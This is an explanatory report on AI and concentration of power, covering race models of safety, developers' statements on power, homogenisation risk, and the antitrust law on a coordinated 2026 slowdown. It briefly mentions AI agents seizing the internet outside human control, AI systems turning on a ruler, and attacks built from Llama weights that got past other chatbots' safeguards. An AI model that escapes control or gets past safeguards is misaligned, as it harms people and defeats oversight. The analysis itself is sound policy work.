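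Technology has concentrated and dispersed military power before. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot riders could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. When smiths learned to work iron, which was plentiful, states could arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Cheap, widely available AI might resemble iron, while frontier models that only a few people are allowed to use resemble bronze.

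### What developers write about power

Leading developers have published warnings about this danger. OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The commitment covers OpenAI's own influence as well as its customers' actions, but the word "unduly" leaves the company to decide how much concentration is acceptable.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by whether those who hold it gained it through a fair process, can be held to account by courts or elections, and act openly.

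Those questions are close to the third test. A refusal trained into the model could matter more than a promise by its makers, but the makers could retrain the model. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models but not necessarily to specialised ones, so outsiders can't be sure whether it applies to some of the systems where the danger might be greatest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranked the sources of this risk in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by other governments and then AI companies, and conceded that naming AI companies was awkward for someone in his position. He was also worried about personal fortunes, and expected AI to create some larger than John D. Rockefeller's, which reached about 2% of American output. He argued that democracy rests partly on the economy's dependence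 on the whole population, a premise he shares with Drago and Laine.

These companies have an interest in the question. A warning that China might seize power with AI is also an argument for letting American developers move quickly. A developer that seems worried about power may find it easier to recruit staff and win regulators' trust. Amodei's admission about AI companies deserves more weight, because it invites regulation of his own company. Even so, Anthropic's seven founders are to hold a majority of its votes, and no charter or essay lets anyone outside the company overrule them.

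### Slow adoption and resilient institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-developed reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. In their account, a new method must first become a useful product, and then people and organisations must rearrange their work around it. Laboratories can speed up only the first step. American factories had electric motors by the end of the nineteenth century, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings.

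Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A brilliant adviser without a budget or legal authority can do little, and society can limit what even a very capable AI system may do. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time directing and checking AI. In that case workers would remain necessary, and the argument of *The Intelligence Curse* would fail at its first step.

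Slow adoption would help most against the loss of labour's leverage. Suppose voters would still have enough influence to pass a new tax system until labour's share of income fell from 52.8% to 25%. If the share fell by one percentage point a year, Americans would have about 28 years, or seven presidential elections, in which to act. At seven points a year, they would have about one election.

The labour market of late 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than their opponents. Barr said at Yale that the use of AI was still limited, and he found little displacement outside some jobs held by younger workers. Three and a half years after GPT-4, most people still earned a living from their work. But AI companies' sales have grown much faster than electricity's did, and companies can adopt software without rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that reorganising a hospital around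 AI is harder than buying it.

Their argument is weaker against a seizure of power. A coup requires only one army or one developer to adopt AI, and armies and developers have strong reasons to move faster than hospitals, law firms and everyone else. Slow change doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment either, since Kulveit and colleagues already assume that change is gradual. Whether institutions use the extra time depends on whether people notice what is happening and agree on a response, and both can be harder when change is slow.

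80,000 Hours lists further reasons why power might stay distributed. The feedback from automated research might be weak. People who hold power today, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it. A would-be dictator might hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on him. Some also think concentrated power could be tolerable, since AI could make everyone rich and a perfectly secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents. Hadshar is not convinced, because nothing would oblige such a ruler to stay kind.

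### How likely it is

Few sources estimate how likely the danger is. 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration likely enough to be "very concerning" but gives no probability. Kulveit and colleagues claim that their outcome is plausible, and Barr presents his as a scenario.

The available numbers concern technology. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the date for a 50% chance of automating all human occupations was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of how voters, armies or tax authorities would respond to AI.

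The argument about tipping depends less on the chance of catastrophe than on how much a tipped market would raise it. Suppose the market has a 30% chance of tipping, and the chance of catastrophe is 6% if it tips and 4% if it doesn't. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 4.6%, and preventing tipping would reduce it only to 4%. If the chance without tipping were 0.5% instead, the overall chance would be about 2.2%, and preventing tipping would remove more than three quarters of it. These figures are invented, but the first case is closer to what Drago and Laine describe, and to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone who agrees with them should value competition policy mostly for reasons other than preventing catastrophe, and look for protection against catastrophe in courts, elections and control of the armed forces.

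## Whether competition makes AI safer or more dangerous

Spreading AI power among more companies could make a disaster more likely, because companies racing to build the most capable AI may each skip precautions that a company without rivals would have taken. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

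### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

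A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

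s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this gives a number above 1, every team chooses full safety.

Suppose two teams each consider losing the race as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and their capabilities range from 0 to 2 (µ = 2). If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team learns its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number, so a less capable team chooses less safety, and the average risk of disaster is 33%.

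If both capabilities are public, the leader only needs to move fast enough to discourage its rival. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the rival's is 1.1. The leader sets its safety at 0.4, because the rival could then match its speed only by abandoning safety, and winning is worth nothing to the rival if disaster is certain. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 42%.

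| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

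In the formula for the case without information, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so halving enmity makes teams exactly as careful as halving their number. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 20% risk instead of 60%. A policymaker who accepted the model could therefore try to make rivals less afraid of losing, for instance by sharing the gains from AI, without reducing their number.

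In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that researchers knew almost nothing about their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their products on public benchmarks, which probably puts them closer to the cases that are more dangerous in the model. This is an argument for secrecy only within the model, which doesn't include a regulator who could use the information to stop a reckless team.

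### What the model assumes

A lone team in this model always chooses full safety, because it has no rival to beat and loses everything in a disaster. The safety of a monopoly is therefore built into the model's assumptions, so the model is not evidence that a real monopoly would be safe. A real monopolist might be overconfident, or bear only part of the harm it caused. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected damage, but the company would have to pay for only $30 million of that damage. The company would profit by skipping the precaution, whether or not it had a rival.

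The model also assumes that the race ends when one developer wins, and that only the winner's caution matters. If developers instead release a series of AI systems, customers and courts can punish a careless company before its next release, and everyone can learn from small accidents. The model's assumptions fit best if automated research soon gives one developer a decisive lead, and poorly if rivals keep catching up.

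In later models, the answer depends more on circumstances. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues modeled developers who tend to copy the most successful strategy and who risk setbacks or punishment if they ignore safety. When a developer can achieve supremacy quickly, those who ignore safety win the race, and society is worse off. When supremacy takes much longer, society would sometimes benefit from more risk-taking, so requiring caution everywhere could do harm.

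Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that a government subsidy to one developer in a race typically reduced the chance of disaster if that developer was much more cautious than its rivals, but often increased it if the developer was only somewhat more cautious. Vipra and Korinek discuss the argument that society should let safety-minded companies keep their lead. Given this finding, a small difference in caution may not justify doing so, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a small difference from a large one.

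Concentration can also speed up dangerous research. Vipra and Korinek point out that a company with monopoly profits can afford larger models than competitors with thin margins can. It can also press its suppliers for cheaper chips. Whether a monopoly moves more slowly than a competitive industry therefore depends on what it does with its profits.

### One flaw in many places

Homogenisation occurs when many organisations rely on the same AI model, or on models with common components. Vipra and Korinek describe several ways this could let a problem at one company harm many others. If a model forecasts demand using gender stereotypes, manufacturers in many industries may make too much of one product and too little of another. If an attacker tampers with a model's training data, the damage can spread to every product other companies build on that model. The developer can also withdraw access,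 which could ruin businesses that had no substitute.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Those computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, so a supplier can be a single point of failure for important services long before it has a monopoly.

Widespread use of one algorithm can do harm even when it doesn't malfunction, as Kleinberg and Raghavan proved for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In a similar but simpler case, two employers each overlook the best applicant 20% of the time using their own judgement and 15% of the time using an algorithm, so each does better with the algorithm. But both overlook her only 4% of the time if they judge independently, compared with 15% if both use the algorithm.

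In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make the same people lose out everywhere. They found that training different systems on the same data reliably had this effect. Results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted it. A hospital and a bank that use the same model may therefore make different mistakes.

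Having several suppliers does not guarantee variety either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated mistakes even when different companies built them. Vipra and Korinek describe a similar problem in security. Researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama model to design attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

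Whether having a variety of AI models makes society safer depends on the kind of failure. Suppose that each model has an independent 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If all hospitals use one model, they have a 1% chance of all losing it at once. If five models each serve a fifth of the hospitals, the chance of losing all five is one in ten billion, and hospitals that still have a working system can take some of the others' patients. But the chance that at least one of the five fails is 4.9%. If a single failure could be catastrophic, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, five models would be almost five times as dangerous as one.

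### Checks from rivals and customers

A company whose customers can't leave has less reason to fix its faults. Vipra and Korinek give privacy safeguards as an example of what such a company might neglect. Gail Slater, who then headed the Department of Justice's antitrust division, argued in a 2025 speech that choices made in building a foundation model can impose the same implicit preferences on a wide range of products, and that competition is the best protection against such bias.

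Rivals can also test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, publishing the results. An employee who thinks her company is reckless can take her expertise to a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Neither check would exist if one company employed nearly everyone who understood the most capable systems. But Vipra and Korinek warn that competing developers could agree to test one another's models leniently.

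### One project, a few licences or open models

Some proposals would end the race by leaving only one developer. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national programme to develop human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

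The best argument for a single project is that it could wait until its AI was safe without fear of losing the race. A national project could do this only if no other country was close behind. It might also frighten other governments into starting a race of their own, which in the model would mean fewer teams but more enmity. An international project would avoid that problem if every capable country joined, but Hausenloy and colleagues leave open whether governments would agree. Either kind of project would give whoever controlled it exclusive access to the best AI, which is one of the conditions that would make seizing power easier.

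A licensing system would let a few companies develop the most capable models under supervision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Inspectors can watch four companies more closely than forty, and the licensees could still expose one another's faults. But they would still race. In the model of the race, cutting the number of teams from five to two when everyone knows all capabilities lowers the risk only from 67% to 42%. The licences would also keep out newcomers, and the licensees would have good reason to lobby for that.

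Open-weight models spread power most widely. Anyone can run such a model without the developer's permission, so the developer cannot withdraw it or charge a monopoly price. Bloomberg Tax's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reports Slater's view that open models remove a significant barrier for start-ups. Open models also let independent researchers look for flaws. The main objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so any dangerous ability it has stays available. Because open models trail the frontier, defenders may have some time to prepare.

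Open models may also leave their users dependent on a supplier in another layer of the industry. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that ten civil society organisations asked European authorities to investigate Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The organisations fear that Europe would trade dependence on a few model developers for dependence on one chip company.

| Proposal | Risk from racing and misuse | Risk from concentrated power |
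|---|---|---|
| One international project | Low, if nobody develops advanced AI outside it | High, unless member states can restrain one another |
| One national project | Low at home, perhaps higher abroad | High |
| A few licensed developers | Moderate, since the licensees still race | Moderate, since licences keep out newcomers |
| Open models | High, if one person's misuse could cause a catastrophe | Low among models, but perhaps not among chip suppliers |

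The best proposal depends partly on how dangerous the models are. Open release is easy to defend for a model that can do little harm, but very hard for one that could help a novice start a pandemic. A government could therefore encourage open models up to some level of danger and restrict the few that exceed it. This would require measuring danger reliably, but developers know much more than regulators about their own models.

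### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow their progress together. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he thought that AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet within about six months. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the president of the European Commission also called for pacing four days later.

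In the race model, a developer might want an agreement rather than slow down alone. With five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If all five promised full safety, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to zero. But one team could secretly lower its safety to 0.7 and raise its chance of winning to 35%. The team would benefit even after accounting for the disasters it might cause, so the teams would need a way to verify the promise.

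Developers have sometimes slowed down on their own. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that didn't meet safety standards. These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race model. But they are weak evidence that developers would still pause in a closer race, because a short pause hurts a company much less than losing its place at the frontier.

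On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

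### When a safety agreement breaks the law

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Plaintiffs must prove that an agreement existed, since rivals may lawfully make the same decision independently. Public statements that progress should slow are some evidence of an agreement, but they don't specify a speed or date. Private contacts could matter more. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that an OpenAI executive said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

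If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, ruling that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

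Much cooperation on safety is nevertheless lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares it to sharing information about cyberattacks, which the American agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By that comparison, developers could tell one another about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. Discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of research is much riskier legally, because developers compete on them.

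The law's suspicion has some basis in experience. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after they and Daimler colluded over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies could have cleaned emissions better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. An agreement to slow AI could likewise slow research on safety, particularly if customers would switch companies to get a safer model.

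### Exemptions and public mandates

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that developers need not wait for one. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

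American competition officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, but said that none had asked. He was also considering new guidance. The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to the headline of Perlman (2026).

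The possible forms of protection differ in who can grant them and whom they restrain.

| Route | Who provides it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Antitrust agencies | Explains when the agencies are unlikely to sue, but does not stop private lawsuits |
| Business review letter | Department of Justice | Does the same for one proposed plan |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Can also stop private lawsuits over the conduct it covers |
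| Public mandate | Congress or a regulator with the power | Tells every developer what to do, so they need no agreement |

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby, yet it quoted one expert who opposed an exemption because industries have often used safety as an excuse to set anticompetitive standards. Guidance would do little to protect companies that coordinated a slowdown, though, because subscribers could still sue them and, if they won, recover three times their losses.

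The Defense Production Act gives companies a narrow defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the federal government. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI could admit smaller developers, require an official to attend every meeting, forbid any discussion of prices and expire after a year or two.

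Congress could also require developers who claim protection to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models pass independent tests, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes. Competition would then continue among open models while developers cooperated at the frontier. But the range of models that are both good enough to attract users and safe enough to publish may be narrow, as the proposal concedes.

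A public mandate avoids the main legal problem because each developer follows a government rule instead of an agreement with its rivals. The government could require everyone to run the same tests before release, or limit the computing power that anyone may use for training. It could also punish cheating, which competitors would struggle to do under a private agreement. But a badly designed mandate could set a standard that only the leader meets, and any mandate would need political support. Donald Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, who has investigated AI companies, said there was "no world" in which he would grant them an antitrust exemption.

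An American mandate or exemption would also leave Chinese developers free to continue at full speed. American companies could slow down for a while and keep their lead if Chinese developers were far behind, but if the gap were small, slowing down would require an agreement between governments, which antitrust law does not prevent.
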